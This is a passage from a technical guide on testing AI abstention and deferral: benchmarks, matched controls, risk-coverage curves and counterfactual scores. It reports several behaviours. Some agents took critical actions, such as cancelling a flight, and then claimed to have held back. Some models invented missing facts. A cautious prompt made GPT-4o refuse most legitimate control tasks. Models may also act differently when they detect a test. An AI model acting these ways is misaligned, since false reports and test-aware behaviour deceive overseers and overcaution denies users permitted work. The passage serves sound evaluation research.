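AbstentionBench contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones, from 20 datasets. Kirichenko and colleagues shortlisted 82 existing datasets and kept 17. They made the other three from maths and science benchmarks by deleting everything before the final question in a copy of each problem. The unanswerable questions fall into six groups: those that have no known answer, rest on a false premise, have an answer that may have changed since training, ask for an opinion, lack background, or leave the user's intention unclear. A small language model decided whether each reply counted as an abstention. It agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample, so a gap of a few points between two tested models may not mean much.

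The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. Across 20 models, recall ranged from nearly perfect on the Known Unknowns set to nearly zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones. A developer who tested on only one of these two sets would therefore have judged the abstention mechanism excellent or absent, depending on the set.

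Two of the models had received extra training in step-by-step reasoning, and Kirichenko and colleagues compared each with the model it was built from. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average, and abstained less even on maths and science problems, the subjects their training had emphasised. A score combining recall with precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate, showed the same trend, so precision did not make up for the drop. The models often invented the missing background. Their written reasoning expressed more doubt than their answers did. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't.

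In Tülu 3, an open model with published checkpoints from each stage of training, recall rose on most kinds of question during the first two stages and fell after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. This suggests a possible cause, and it fits the earlier account of how rewarding correct answers can train a model not to abstain.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, but newer ones show similar effects on other benchmarks. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) used 6,069 image-instruction pairs to test models that plan a robot's actions. Abstention rates ranged from 9.2% to 39.0%, and GPT 5.4 abstained less when its reasoning effort was set higher.

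*DeclineCraft* helps to explain what such a drop means, because it also reports how often models attempt answerable questions. These are its results for Gemini 2.5 Flash with the thinking mode off and on:

| | Abstains on unanswerable questions | Declines answerable questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documents, thinking off | 45.0% | 30.1% | 14.9 points |
| No documents, thinking on | 6.7% | 4.1% | 2.6 points |
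| One document search, thinking off | 87.7% | 21.3% | 66.4 points |
| One document search, thinking on | 73.7% | 4.0% | 69.7 points |

Thinking made the model answer more questions in both settings. Without documents, the model had little basis for telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones, and thinking removed most of the difference in how often it declined each kind. With documents, thinking made it miss more of the unanswerable questions but wrongly decline far fewer of the answerable ones, so that difference grew slightly. Someone who looked only at the first column would conclude that thinking damaged abstention in both settings.

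### Whether agents ask or stop

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains seven versions of each of 48 computer tasks. One version is complete. In each of the others, the goal, the context or the constraints are ambiguous or missing. The complete version of one task asks for the number of lines in a file. The version with an ambiguous goal asks for a suitable summary of the file, and the version with a missing goal names the file without saying what to produce. Five models attempted every version in four harnesses (the software that passes instructions and tools to a model), for a total of 20,160 runs.

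Agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs with complete instructions, 12.5% of runs with the goal missing, and none with the constraints missing. In three of the harnesses, agents asked for clarification in only 8.5% to 10.7% of the runs with incomplete instructions. In the fourth, NullClaw, the same models asked in 26.6%. Testing a model in one harness is therefore weak evidence of how often it will ask in another.

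The zero for missing constraints is the hardest result in the benchmark to interpret. The agent had to obey restrictions that its instructions no longer mentioned. A person reading the same instructions might also see no reason to ask, so many of these runs may not be fair tests of whether an agent asks when it should. The runs with missing goals are better test cases, because anyone who receives a file name and no task can see that something is missing.

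Nobody replied to the agents' questions, so Huang and colleagues estimated how much replies would have helped. When an agent asked a question during a run, they replaced that run's result with the average result for the complete version of the same task. Estimated success rose from 12.5% to 36.6% on tasks with missing goals, but only from zero to 3.2% on tasks with missing constraints. The estimate assumes that the user supplies everything the agent needs and that the agent then works as well as it would have with complete instructions.

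AgentAbstain also includes problems that appear only after the agent has started work. Each of its 263 task pairs has one version the agent should complete and one where it should refuse or ask. Across 17 models, agents correctly handled 80.6% of the versions they should complete and 59.1% of those where they should refuse or ask. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both versions right in 59.5% of pairs. Conflicting evidence was the hardest category, with both versions right in 28% of pairs, and a missing tool was the easiest, at 67%. In some tasks, the agent should stop because of the possible damage, even though the instructions are clear. Chow's rule covers these too, since the more harm an error would do, the lower the chance of error at which the agent should hand over.

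For an agent, the timing matters as much as the decision to stop. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In 2.6% of runs that called for abstention, the agent took the critical action and then claimed to have held back. A tester who reads only the final message would count those runs as successes, so Liu and colleagues also check the log of tool calls. In tasks where the problem appeared only during the work, 74% of failures came after a tool had returned evidence of it.

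*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) builds longer tasks of this kind by modifying existing programming and database problems. Each task contains several blockers, such as a missing fact or a contradiction, that people have confirmed are real obstacles. The agent must resolve all of them to pass, and its score falls if it asks needless questions. A 32-billion-parameter model got better at asking questions when its training rewarded this score.

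### An escalation option that a clean test never used

*Probabilistic Sensing, Deterministic Authority* (Besanson, 2026) reports an experiment closely related to the problem of an untriggered safeguard. A model reads a document and reports whether the document records an approval and where it says the data are stored. Ordinary code then combines these facts with others to allow or deny a request. If the model's scores don't clearly support one value for a fact, that fact counts as unknown. The system can then deny the request or escalate it to someone else for a decision.

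Besanson damaged the documents in a controlled way. At the 10% level, each of the two statements had a 10% chance of damage, which either removed it or added a comment that contradicted it. The same applied at 30%. One of the two models tested, Jev, gave these results on 700 requests at each level:

| Chance of damage to each statement | Decided when unknowns are escalated | Wrong verdicts among these | Wrong verdicts when unknowns are denied |
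|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 700 (coverage 1.00) | 0 | 0 of 700 |
| 10% | 592 (coverage 0.85) | 2 (0.3%) | 30 of 700 (4.3%) |
| 30% | 420 (coverage 0.60) | 7 (1.7%) | 75 of 700 (10.7%) |

A verdict counts as wrong here if it differs from the one the true facts would have produced. On clean documents, the two policies gave identical results because Jev never reported an unknown. A system with its escalation route disconnected would have produced the same results on those documents. The policies differed only when Besanson supplied inputs that triggered the mechanism.

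At the 30% level, the system escalated 280 requests. Denying them all would have been wrong in 68 cases and right in the other 212, so escalating them prevented about one wrong denial for every four escalations. Whether that's worthwhile depends on how serious a wrong denial is and how well the recipient decides the escalated requests.

One of the seven remaining errors was unsafe, meaning the system allowed a request it should have denied. The approval in that document had expired, but an added comment said the approval log was empty. Jev accepted the comment, and the code happened to allow requests with no recorded approval under those conditions. Escalation couldn't help because Jev reported a definite value. In the full study, all 13 unsafe verdicts came from three documents, each with a contradictory statement about the approval. A tester who only deleted statements would have missed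 this weakness.

The other model, Claude Haiku 4.5, escalated 24% of the clean requests, even though their documents were undamaged. It did so because its scores did not separate documents that recorded no approval well enough to meet the permitted error rate, so the fitted thresholds never let it report "no approval". A clean test can therefore trigger the mechanism often and still provide little information about how it reacts to bad evidence.

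### How built cases mislead

Building a case can leave traces in it. SQuAD 2.0, one of the datasets in AbstentionBench, is a well-known early attempt to avoid them. Released in 2018, it has more than 50,000 unanswerable questions that crowd workers wrote to look answerable from a paragraph. But a writer has only a few quick ways to make a question unanswerable, such as swapping a name or inserting "never". A system trained on thousands of these questions can learn to recognize those edits instead of checking the paragraph.

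Deleting information also leaves traces. A maths problem reduced to its final sentence is much shorter than a complete one, and a placeholder in a form shows that something is missing. The clinical-notes classifier discussed earlier reacted to visible signs like these but not to edits that left none. Besanson's experiment carries the same risk because the documents used to fit the thresholds and those used for testing had the same headers, filler text and noise templates, although the wording of the key statements differed.

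Absurd cases also make a mechanism look better than it is. The hospital's classifier might defer on every photograph of a bicycle and still answer confidently on most children's scans. The tester should include cases close to the boundary, where a careful person would need a moment to notice the problem, and report their results separately from those for the easy cases.

Developers can also train a model to do well on a benchmark. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* rewrote the replies in 2.5% of the examples used to fine-tune four small open models. Replies that abstained made the models abstain more on separate unanswerable questions, and replies that answered made them abstain less. But recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains, also rises if the model becomes more reluctant to answer anything, so higher recall alone doesn't show better judgement.

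It helps to keep test cases private and make new ones for each test. AgentAbstain includes software that generates fresh tasks and checks that the version the agent should complete can be completed. Three people each reviewed the same 100 pairs and judged 94% to 98% of them well designed. *DeclineCraft* checks for leaked answers by comparing models with GPT-OSS 120B, which can't have seen the newer pages, so its 19.8% accuracy shows what guessing can achieve. No model with an unknown training cut-off did better, so the comparison gives no sign that any of them had learned the pages.

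A language model may also detect that a case is a test, perhaps from invented company names or unusually tidy wording, and behave more cautiously than it would in real use. The tester can reduce this risk by building cases from real logs and keeping their format, spelling mistakes and irrelevant details.

### Matched pairs and answerable controls

A test containing only cases where the system should abstain can't distinguish good judgement from constant refusal. In one test in *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), all 100 questions called for abstention. GPT-4o abstained on none of them by default and on all 100 when instructed to abstain if evidence was missing. This shows that it can follow the instruction, but a program that always printed "I don't know" would also have scored 100%. For the same reason, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) avoid using recall as a main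 measure in *Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation*.

The remedy is to pair every built case with an answerable version that differs only in supplying the missing fact. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested agents on 120 hazardous requests that lacked some information, confirmation or permission, and on 24 controls that supplied it. A cautious system prompt raised the share of hazardous requests that GPT-4o blocked from 53.3% to 83.3%, but cut the number of controls it completed from 19 to 1. Without the controls, the prompt would have looked like an improvement. A separate check that ran before each tool call blocked 90.0% of the hazardous requests and still let GPT-4o complete 22 of the 24 controls. Each control moves the completion rate by about four points, so small differences mean little, but a fall from 19 to 1 is too large to be chance.

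Scoring whole pairs removes the reward for indiscriminate behaviour. Suppose a system abstains with probability a, whatever the case says. It gets both halves of a pair right with probability

a × (1 − a).

A system that abstains at random with probability a, whichever version of a task it sees, has an a(1 − a) chance of abstaining on the version where it should and acting on the other. That chance is zero if the system always or never abstains, and it peaks at 25% when a = 0.5. AgentAbstain counts a pair as correct only if the system handles both versions correctly, so its best result of 59.5% reflects some ability to tell them apart.

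Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, applied the idea to recent models with 194 multiple-choice questions drawn from Arctic research. In one version of each question, the correct answer is among the options. In the other, a further wrong answer replaces it. Both offer the option to abstain. Eight models answered each version three times at high reasoning effort, including these four:

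| Model | Abstains, correct answer missing | Abstains, correct answer present | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 74.1% | 63.0% | 11.1 points |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.9% | 36.1% | 10.8 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10.3% | 6.4% | 3.9 points |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 2.1% | 0.2% | 1.9 points |

The second column shows that Astra abstains on most questions anyway, so the first column alone exaggerates how much better it is than the other models at recognising a missing answer. The average difference across all eight models was only 5.05 points, and only Astra and Fable 5.1 showed a statistically reliable change after correcting for the number of comparisons. A program that always abstained would get half of the 388 question versions right and outscore seven of the eight models.

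The benchmark scores all of Astra's abstentions in the second column as over-abstention, but it shouldn't, because a model may not know which option is correct even when the correct one is listed. The published rates imply that when the correct answer was present and Astra chose to answer, it was right about 90% of the time. Sol answered almost everything and was right about 58% of the time. Astra may have been declining questions it would have got wrong. To find out, a tester would have to remove the abstention option and record Astra's answers to those questions. Some of the answers marked correct may also be wrong, because no expert reviewed the questions.

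If the tester edits only one half of a pair, signs of the edit can become a cue. When the tester deletes a necessary sentence from one copy, it's a good idea to delete an irrelevant sentence of similar length from the other. Both copies then show signs of editing, but only one lacks the needed fact. The hospital can do the same by blacking out a strip of empty background on each original scan. If the classifier defers on those scans too, it's reacting to the black strip rather than to the missing area that matters.

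### Checking whether built cases look built

A basic classifier can reveal many of these traces before the test begins. The tester collects, say, 200 built cases and 200 real ones that labellers have marked "not determinable", and trains the classifier on half of each to tell them apart. It needs only simple features, such as length, punctuation and common words for text, or brightness and file size for images. If the two groups look alike, the classifier should be right on about half of the remaining 200 cases, give or take 7 percentage points. A result of 85% means built cases are easy to recognise, and the tester can use the features the classifier relies on to work out what to fix.

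The real cases in this comparison have to be unanswerable too. If the tester compares constructed cases with ordinary ones, the classifier may tell them apart by detecting the missing information, which is what the system under test is supposed to do.

The same tool can compare the two halves of each matched pair, provided its input shouldn't reveal which half is which. With SQuAD 2.0, that means giving it the question without the paragraph. It should be hard to tell from the question alone whether the paragraph answers it, so a high score would suggest cues in the wording. Both halves of a pair must go into the same set, either training or test. Otherwise the classifier is tested on near copies of its training cases with the opposite label, which can push its score below 50% and hide a real cue.

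Cases that pass this check may still be unrealistic, because a large language model can detect patterns that word counts miss. It also helps to compare abstention rates on the built answerable controls and on similar real cases, which should be about the same. If the system abstains on 20% of the controls and 2% of the real cases, something about the built material is causing the extra abstentions.

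When there are no real cases to compare the built ones with, such as for a fault that has never happened, the tester can ask someone who knows the equipment whether the built cases are plausible. The tester should replace them with real cases as soon as the first ones arrive.

### Why built cases give no trigger rate

The hospital's damaged scans triggered a deferral 80% of the time, and their originals 2% of the time. Neither figure says how many deferrals to expect in a month. Let d be the share of scans in real use that have the detector fault. Then

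trigger rate = d × 0.80 + (1 − d) × 0.02.

The test measured deferral rates of 0.80 on damaged scans and 0.02 on undamaged ones, but it can't be used to estimate d, the share of scans with the fault in actual use, because the tester chose how many damaged scans to include. At 100,000 scans a month, if the fault affects one scan in 1,000, the radiologist receives about 2,080 scans, of which 80 have the fault. If it affects one in 20, the radiologist receives 5,900, of which 4,000 have it. The classifier behaves the same way in both cases, but the second takes nearly three times as much of the radiologist's time.

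Besanson's coverage figures depend on the experimenter's choices in the same way. Each document had two statements, so a 10% chance of damage to each affects about 19% of documents, and a 30% chance affects about 51%. Jev escalated 15% of requests at the lower level and 40% at the higher, or roughly four-fifths of the damaged documents each time. That proportion describes how the mechanism responds to this kind of damage, while the fall in coverage to 0.85 and then 0.60 mostly reflects how much damage Besanson added.

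Reweighting can't recover a real-use rate from built cases, because they have no inclusion probability. The hospital has to estimate d from maintenance records or from a random sample of real scans. Even then, the 0.80 applies to real faults only if they resemble the black strips. A fault that dims the whole image might produce a very different figure.

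## Scoring answered and withheld cases together

To score withheld cases, the tester needs both their forced answers and their true labels. In a normal month, the hospital's classifier defers 2,000 scans, which the tester can then divide into 800 justified deferrals and 1,200 over-abstentions.

### Recording the forced answers

If the rejector runs after the predictor, the tester only has to log the answer the predictor already produced. A language model that replies "I don't know" has produced no answer, so the tester has to ask again with a prompt that rules out abstaining.

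The second prompt, which forces the model to answer, can also change what it answers. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* collected forced answers by telling models never to abstain and to make their best guess. The share of correct answers was 6.8 percentage points higher among those the models had withheld than among those a separate confidence signal would have withheld. In two checks that allowed for answers changing between prompts, the gap was 1.3 and 14.8 points. A tester should therefore keep the two prompts as similar as possible and count how often the answer changes on cases that the model answers under both.

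### The counterfactual score

Choe and colleagues define a system's *counterfactual score* as its average score if it could not abstain. When the score is accuracy,

counterfactual score = coverage × accuracy on answered cases + (1 − coverage) × accuracy of the forced answers.

For the hospital this is 0.98 × 98.12% + 0.02 × 60% = 97.36%. The last term matters when someone may have to rely on the hidden answers. Choe and colleagues give the example of a car that tries to return control to a driver who isn't paying attention. Another of their examples is an auditor who wants to know whether a system that predicts reoffending is less accurate for some demographic groups, including on the cases it passes to judges.

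Accuracy on answered cases is a poor substitute for the counterfactual score. In a simulation by Choe and colleagues, two classifiers had counterfactual scores of 86% and 74%, but they scored 86% and 81% on the cases they answered, so the gap between them shrank from 12 points to 5.

Suppose the hospital buys its classifier from a vendor who keeps the withheld answers secret. The hospital can see that 96,160 of the 98,000 answers are right. The 2,000 withheld answers could all be wrong or all be right, so the counterfactual score lies somewhere between 96.16% and 98.16%. Testing ten times as many scans leaves the range just as wide, because the vendor also withholds the answers for the additional deferred scans.

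The range narrows only if the system abstains with some randomness, so that answered cases can represent similar withheld ones. Choe and colleagues predict each case's score from its features, then correct the prediction using the answered cases, weighted by how likely each was to be answered. In simulations with 2,000 cases, their 95% intervals missed the true difference between two classifiers 5% of the time, as they should. Intervals based on the prediction alone, using the same learning method, missed it 64% of the time. The approach also requires test cases that the system did not see in training.

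A high counterfactual score doesn't mean the system abstains well. Choe and colleagues contrast this score with an older measure that counts a withheld wrong answer as a success and a withheld right answer as a failure. In their example, two classifiers abstain on the same 40% of cases. On those cases, one would have been right 80% of the time and the other 60%. The more accurate classifier has the better counterfactual score, 0.90 against 0.80, but the worse score on the older measure, 0.66 against 0.72.

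The older measure would give the hospital a score of (96,160 + 800) ÷ 100,000 = 96.96%, which is lower than the 97.36% it would get with deferral switched off, even though deferral saves it 6,000 units a month. The ranking is wrong because the measure counts an unnecessary handover as being as bad as a wrong answer, when the handover costs the hospital 1 unit and the wrong answer costs it 10.

### Revealing a random share of withheld answers

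Choe and colleagues propose that regulators require vendors to give evaluators a version of the system that reveals its answer on a small random share of abstentions. The vendor and the evaluator agree on the share. The evaluator can then test answers the system would normally withhold, and the vendor doesn't have to hand over the classifier.

With a 5% reveal, the hospital would see about 100 of the month's 2,000 withheld answers. About 40 would be wrong, which is compatible with a true error rate between 30% and 50%. Each revealed answer represents 20 deferrals, so the 40 wrong answers give an estimate of 800 justified deferrals a month. The estimated saving is between 4,000 and 8,000 units, so one month is enough to establish that deferring is worthwhile. After a year, with 1,200 revealed answers, the range would narrow to between 5,400 and 6,600 units.

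The tester would need to reveal a larger share of the withheld answers if the classifier's error rate on deferred scans were closer to 10%, the rate above which deferring is worthwhile. If the classifier were wrong on 12% of those scans, 100 revealed answers would typically contain 12 errors. Judging from that sample, the true rate could be anywhere from 6% to 20%, so the tester couldn't tell whether it was above 10%.

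The vendor must not choose which answers to reveal. Otherwise it could show 100 correct answers out of the 1,200 available to make every deferral look unnecessary, or 100 wrong ones to make every deferral look justified. If some deferrals were exempt, such as scans with missing data, the evaluator still couldn't learn those answers. Revealing an answer needn't affect the patient, because the answer can go to the evaluator while the radiologist reads the scan as usual.

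Choe and colleagues want such a rule partly because vendors can use abstention to limit their liability. They cite a US investigation of Tesla's Autopilot that, by their account, found 16 incidents in which the system returned control to the driver seconds before a crash. An error rate that excludes everything after the handover would omit those crashes and make the system look safer than it was.

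### The risk-coverage curve

A tester who has the forced answers can also work out what would happen at other thresholds. A *risk-coverage curve* plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold moves. For the scans, the bands give three points:

| Threshold | Coverage | Selective risk | Deferrals in a random sample of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 80% | 0.50% | 200 |
| 0.90 | 98% | 1.88% | 20 |
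| No deferral | 100% | 2.64% | 0 |

A rarely used mechanism operates near the full-coverage end of the curve, where the estimate depends on few withheld cases. In a random sample of 1,000 scans, the drop in error rate from 2.64% to 1.88% depends on 20 deferred scans, about eight of which had wrong forced answers. Eight errors in 20 are compatible with a true rate from 19% to 64%. The curve still looks smooth there because neighboring points share most of their cases. An enriched sample with sampling weights makes that end of the curve much more reliable.

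*Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* provides a real curve for Gemini 2.0 Flash on 300 questions about videos. The error rate was 23.6% at 98.7% coverage, which implies four withheld answers, and 9.4% at 63.7% coverage, which implies 109. The curve is good evidence that raising the threshold a long way reduces errors, but four withheld answers are too few to show whether a threshold that rarely triggers helps.

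A curve also holds only for the conditions of the test. With 6 video frames instead of 18, the same threshold still gave 9% errors, but coverage fell from 63.7% to 53.7%. Selective risk alone would not have shown that the system answered about 30 fewer questions. The median confidence stayed at 0.9, which, according to the study, suggests that confidence doesn't track the available evidence. Some scores did fall, though, because fewer answers met the threshold.

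### What area summaries hide

Researchers often reduce the curve to one number, the area under it:

area = ∫ r(c) dc, for c from 0 to 1,

where r(c) is the selective risk at coverage c. The area is the average selective risk over all possible coverages, and lower is better. It depends heavily on how accurate the system was to begin with.

Gu and Hopkins (2023), in *On the Evaluation of Neural Selective Prediction Methods for Natural Language Processing*, illustrate this with a related curve on which a larger area is better. One system gets six of ten cases right and has an area of 0.863, while another gets nine right and has an area of 0.865. The areas are almost equal, but random confidence scores would have given about 0.64 for the first system and 0.91 for the second, so the first system's confidence scores are better than random and the second's are worse.

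Their alternative, *refinement*, pairs every right answer with every wrong one and calculates the share of pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence. It is 0 at worst, averages 0.5 for random confidence scores, and is 1 for a perfect ranking. The system with six right answers misranks 7 of its 24 pairs and scores 0.71. The system with nine right answers misranks 7 of 9 and scores 0.22.

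Refinement separates confidence from accuracy, but it still averages over the whole range of scores. Suppose that the hospital's confidence score stopped distinguishing the 2,000 worst scans from the 18,000 in the middle band. The 2,000 deferred scans would then be a random draw from those 20,000, and the measures would change as follows, assuming that the order within each band is random:

| | Original scores | Lowest and middle bands mixed |
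|---|---|---|
| Area under the risk-coverage curve | 0.67% | 0.73% |
| Refinement | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Errors among the 2,000 deferred scans | 800 | 224 |
| Monthly saving from deferral | 6,000 units | 240 units |

The mechanism would lose 96% of its value, but neither summary would change enough to alarm anyone. A tester should therefore report selective risk at the coverage the system actually uses, along with the error rate among withheld cases.

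### Random deferral and perfect ranking

A selective risk of 1.88% is hard to judge without something to compare it with. Random deferral provides a lower bar, since it shows what the system would achieve if its confidence score carried no information. For the other end of the scale, Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, use a perfect ranking that withholds wrong answers before any right ones. If a is the accuracy without abstention and c is the coverage, the best possible accuracy on the answered cases is

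a ÷ c when c is above a, and 100% otherwise.

For the scans, 0.9736 ÷ 0.98 = 99.35%, which leaves a selective risk of 0.65%.

| How the hospital picks 2,000 scans to defer | Wrong answers withheld | Selective risk | Change in monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 53 | 2.64% | +1,472 units |
| Score below 0.90 | 800 | 1.88% | −6,000 units |
| Perfect ranking | 2,000 | 0.65% | −18,000 units |

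The mechanism's share of the possible gain is

(2.64 − 1.88) ÷ (2.64 − 0.65) = 38%.

No system can be expected to reach 100%, because perfect ranking requires knowing in advance which answers are wrong. If every scan in the lowest band has a 40% chance of error given what the image shows, no score could separate the 800 errors from the correct answers, and 38% may be the highest achievable result. Rabanser and Papernot attribute the shortfall to several causes, including noise in the data, a model too weak for the task, poor ranking and sampling error. Only some of these are faults in the confidence score. The paper also finds that standard recalibration, which rescales scores without reordering them, does little to reduce the shortfall. Recalibration can still change how many cases fall below a fixed threshold.

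The same approach helps compare two systems that abstain at different rates. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first gives a wrong answer to 0.05% of all questions and the second to 8%, but the second might also reach 99% if it answered only its most confident 5%. Adjusting one system's threshold until both have the same coverage allows a fair comparison of their selective risks.

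At equal coverage, lower risk can still come from better answers instead of better abstentions. Zhang and colleagues separate the two:

selective risk = r₀ ÷ c − G − ((1 − c) ÷ c) × D

Here r₀ is the starting model's error rate without abstention, G is the net number of answers corrected by further training divided by the number of questions answered, and D is the share of withheld cases that the starting model would have got wrong. The hospital did no further training, so G is zero and the formula gives 2.69% − 0.82%, or about 1.88%.

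Zhang and colleagues applied this to TruthRL, a method that trains a language model to abstain. Across nine combinations of models and datasets, 84.3% of the answers it withheld would have been wrong. For a model without this training that used a good external confidence score, the figure was 84.6%. TruthRL's advantage came from answering more questions correctly, but a tester who compared only the selective risks would have attributed that advantage to better abstention.

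### Matched controls in a robot study

Random deferral is an easy baseline to beat. *AEGIS* (Chen, 2026), a company preprint, used a stricter baseline for a simulated robot arm. A small model controls the arm, and a detector predicts failure from the model's internal activations. When the detector's score crosses a threshold, a model about nine times larger temporarily takes over.

Handing over to a stronger model can help even at badly chosen moments, so Chen added two controls. A "random" control handed over at the same rate but at random steps. A "blind" control matched the number of handovers and their timing within the episode without using the detector. Each policy ran the same 700 episodes, of which the small model alone failed 646.

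| When the larger model takes over | Failures turned into successes | Successes turned into failures |
|---|---|---|
| When the detector predicts failure | 65 (10.1%) | 10 |
| Blind, same number and timing | 30 (4.6%) | 17 |
| At random, same rate | 33 (5.1%) | 10 |

A comparison with the small model alone would have attributed all 65 recoveries to the detector. The controls suggest that about half would have happened anyway, just because the larger model ran for part of the time. Running the larger model throughout recovered 31.9% of the failures, so the detector still missed most of the recoveries the larger model could make.

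The size of the detector's advantage is also uncertain. Some episodes gave different results on different machines, and Chen redrew the results 2,000 times from the available runs. The detector stayed ahead every time, but its median lead fell from 5.4 to 2.5 points over the blind control and from 5.0 to 2.7 over the random one. A rival method, described as returning the small model to an earlier point to try again, recovered 15.5% of the failures. The evidence comes from a single simulated benchmark, so it supports the controls more strongly than the detector.

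Counting the successes that interventions spoil also matters. Chen cites an earlier study of language models in which a failure predictor ranked cases very well (0.94, where 0.5 is chance), but acting on its warnings lowered task success by 26 percentage points because the interventions disrupted runs that were going well.

The hospital can build a matched control without running any new scans. Suppose all 2,000 deferrals come from one clinic with old equipment, which sends 10,000 scans a month, and the classifier gets 1,000 of those wrong. Deferring 2,000 scans at random across all clinics would withhold 53 wrong answers, but deferring 2,000 at random from that clinic would withhold 200, which is the fairer baseline. The mechanism withholds 800, so its score also helps distinguish wrong answers from right ones within the clinic.

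### Whether abstentions follow the stated threshold

Some language models have no separate rejector. The prompt states a threshold, and the model is supposed to answer only if its chance of being right is higher. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* tested whether models do this. It used 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, taken from three stages of training, and asked them short factual questions. The prompt gave a threshold and the score for abstaining. Half of the prompts also had a line telling the model to reply only with its answer or with "I abstain". The average abstention rates on 500 questions were:

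| Stated threshold | Without the line | With the line |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 24% | 93% |
| 0.75 | 20% | 91% |
| 0.9 | 19% | 92% |

At a threshold of 0.75, naming the option to abstain raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With the option named, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 points (95% interval, 0.4 to 1.2). Without the option named, the same increase lowered abstention by 5.5 points. When the option was named, the models abstained about as much under a lenient threshold as under a strict one, so a tester could not conclude from the 91% alone that they were following a cautious rule.

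An abstention rate of 93% has little room to rise, which could explain the flat rates in the right-hand column but not the fall in the other column. Four other models abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions with the line, and their rates rose by at most 3.4 points. A model could also be following the rule but badly underestimating its chance of success. One version abstained on 483 of 500 questions at a threshold of 0.5, which would be correct if it estimated its chance of success at below 50% on each. When forced to answer those questions, it was right 32% of the time.

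A count of abstentions can't settle such questions, so the study used several checks:

| Check | What a system that follows the threshold does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the stated threshold | Abstains at least as often | −0.8 points with the line, −5.5 without |
| Track each question across thresholds | Never declines at a low threshold and answers at a higher one | Inconsistent on 13.5% of questions on average without the line, and up to 40% for one version |
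| State the chance that its answer is right | Gives the answer only if that chance exceeds the threshold | 0.037 on a scale from 0 (threshold ignored) to 1 (threshold followed exactly) |
| Compare its abstentions with another confidence signal's at the same coverage | Withholds no more right answers than the other signal would | Varied with the model, the signal and the grading |

A system can pass one check and fail another. Two larger models took account of the threshold when the prompt supplied the probability, but their abstentions on their own answers changed by only 2.6 and 3.4 points. Passing the first two checks is necessary but not sufficient, because a system that always abstains also passes them.

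Training didn't reliably solve the problem. The study fine-tuned one model on examples of when to answer at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. At 0.3, which was not in those examples, the model answered 17% of questions, fewer than the 31% it answered at the stricter 0.5. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised the share of questions it answered at 0.75 from 1% to more than 90%. A tester should therefore repeat part of the test with harmless changes to the prompt.

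The hospital's threshold sits outside the classifier, so raising it can only increase deferrals. The study also tested an external threshold, using a confidence score recalibrated on labelled questions. A threshold of 0.5 achieved about 39% of the gain available from perfect selection, compared with 11% when the models decided for themselves with the "I abstain" line. But an external threshold doesn't correct errors in the confidence score, and when the calibration questions came from a different dataset, it could do worse than always abstaining.

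These were all open models with at most 32 billion parameters. In Kalai and colleagues' own test, four leading commercial models did abstain more as the stated threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 each would have scored higher by always abstaining. Testers can't assume that either result holds for a newer model, so they need to run the checks on it.

### A scoring sheet

The hospital can put the results on one page. This version uses the enriched sample of 1,200 scans, weighted back to a normal month, and assumes a radiologist who is always right:

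| Entry | Labelled scans | Estimate for the month | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justified deferrals | 160 | 800 | 700 to 900 |
| Over-abstentions | 240 | 1,200 | 1,100 to 1,300 |
| Missed occasions | 34 | 1,840 | about 1,100 to 2,600 |
| Correct answers | 766 | 96,160 | about 95,400 to 96,900 |
| Coverage | | 98% | known from the logs |
| Selective risk | 34 of 800 | 1.88% | 1.1% to 2.6% |
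| Total cost with deferral | | 20,400 units | about 13,000 to 28,000 |
| Saving compared with answering everything | | 6,000 units | 5,000 to 7,000 |

The total cost is uncertain, mostly because testing found only a few errors above the threshold. The saving from deferral is much more precise because those errors cost the same with or without deferral and cancel out. The tester should therefore calculate the difference between two policies on the same cases instead of comparing two totals with wide intervals.

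The sheet should also state how the tester recognised an abstention, since the coding method can change the count.

The evaluator should fill in the same entries for each important subgroup, choosing the subgroups before labelling so that nobody can pick out a chance result afterwards. For the new scanner's 500 middle-band scans, the sheet would show about 200 missed occasions a month and no deferrals. Answering those scans costs 2,000 units a month, while deferring them all would cost 500, so the hospital should defer them until it has a better score for that machine.

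Subgroups can differ just as much among the deferred scans. Suppose two clinics each account for 1,000 of the month's deferrals, and the forced answers are wrong on 70% of them at the first clinic and 10% at the second. Together they give the same 800 justified deferrals and saving of 6,000 units, but all of the saving comes from the first clinic. At the second, deferral produces no net saving, and 900 patients a month wait for a radiologist even though the classifier would have been right.

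## Testing what happens after the case is handed over

So far, the radiologist in the scan example has read every deferred scan correctly and without delay, and deferral has saved the hospital group 0.06 units per scan. Suppose instead that the radiologist gets 15% of the deferred scans wrong. The value formula from the section on tests without an abstention then gives

0.02 × (0.40 × 10 − 1 − 0.15 × 10) = 0.02 × (4 − 1 − 1.5) = 0.03 units per scan.

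At an error rate of 30%, deferring gains the group nothing, and at 35% it loses the group 1,000 units a month. The classifier defers the same 2,000 scans, 800 of which it would have got wrong, so testing only the trigger gives the same result at every error rate.

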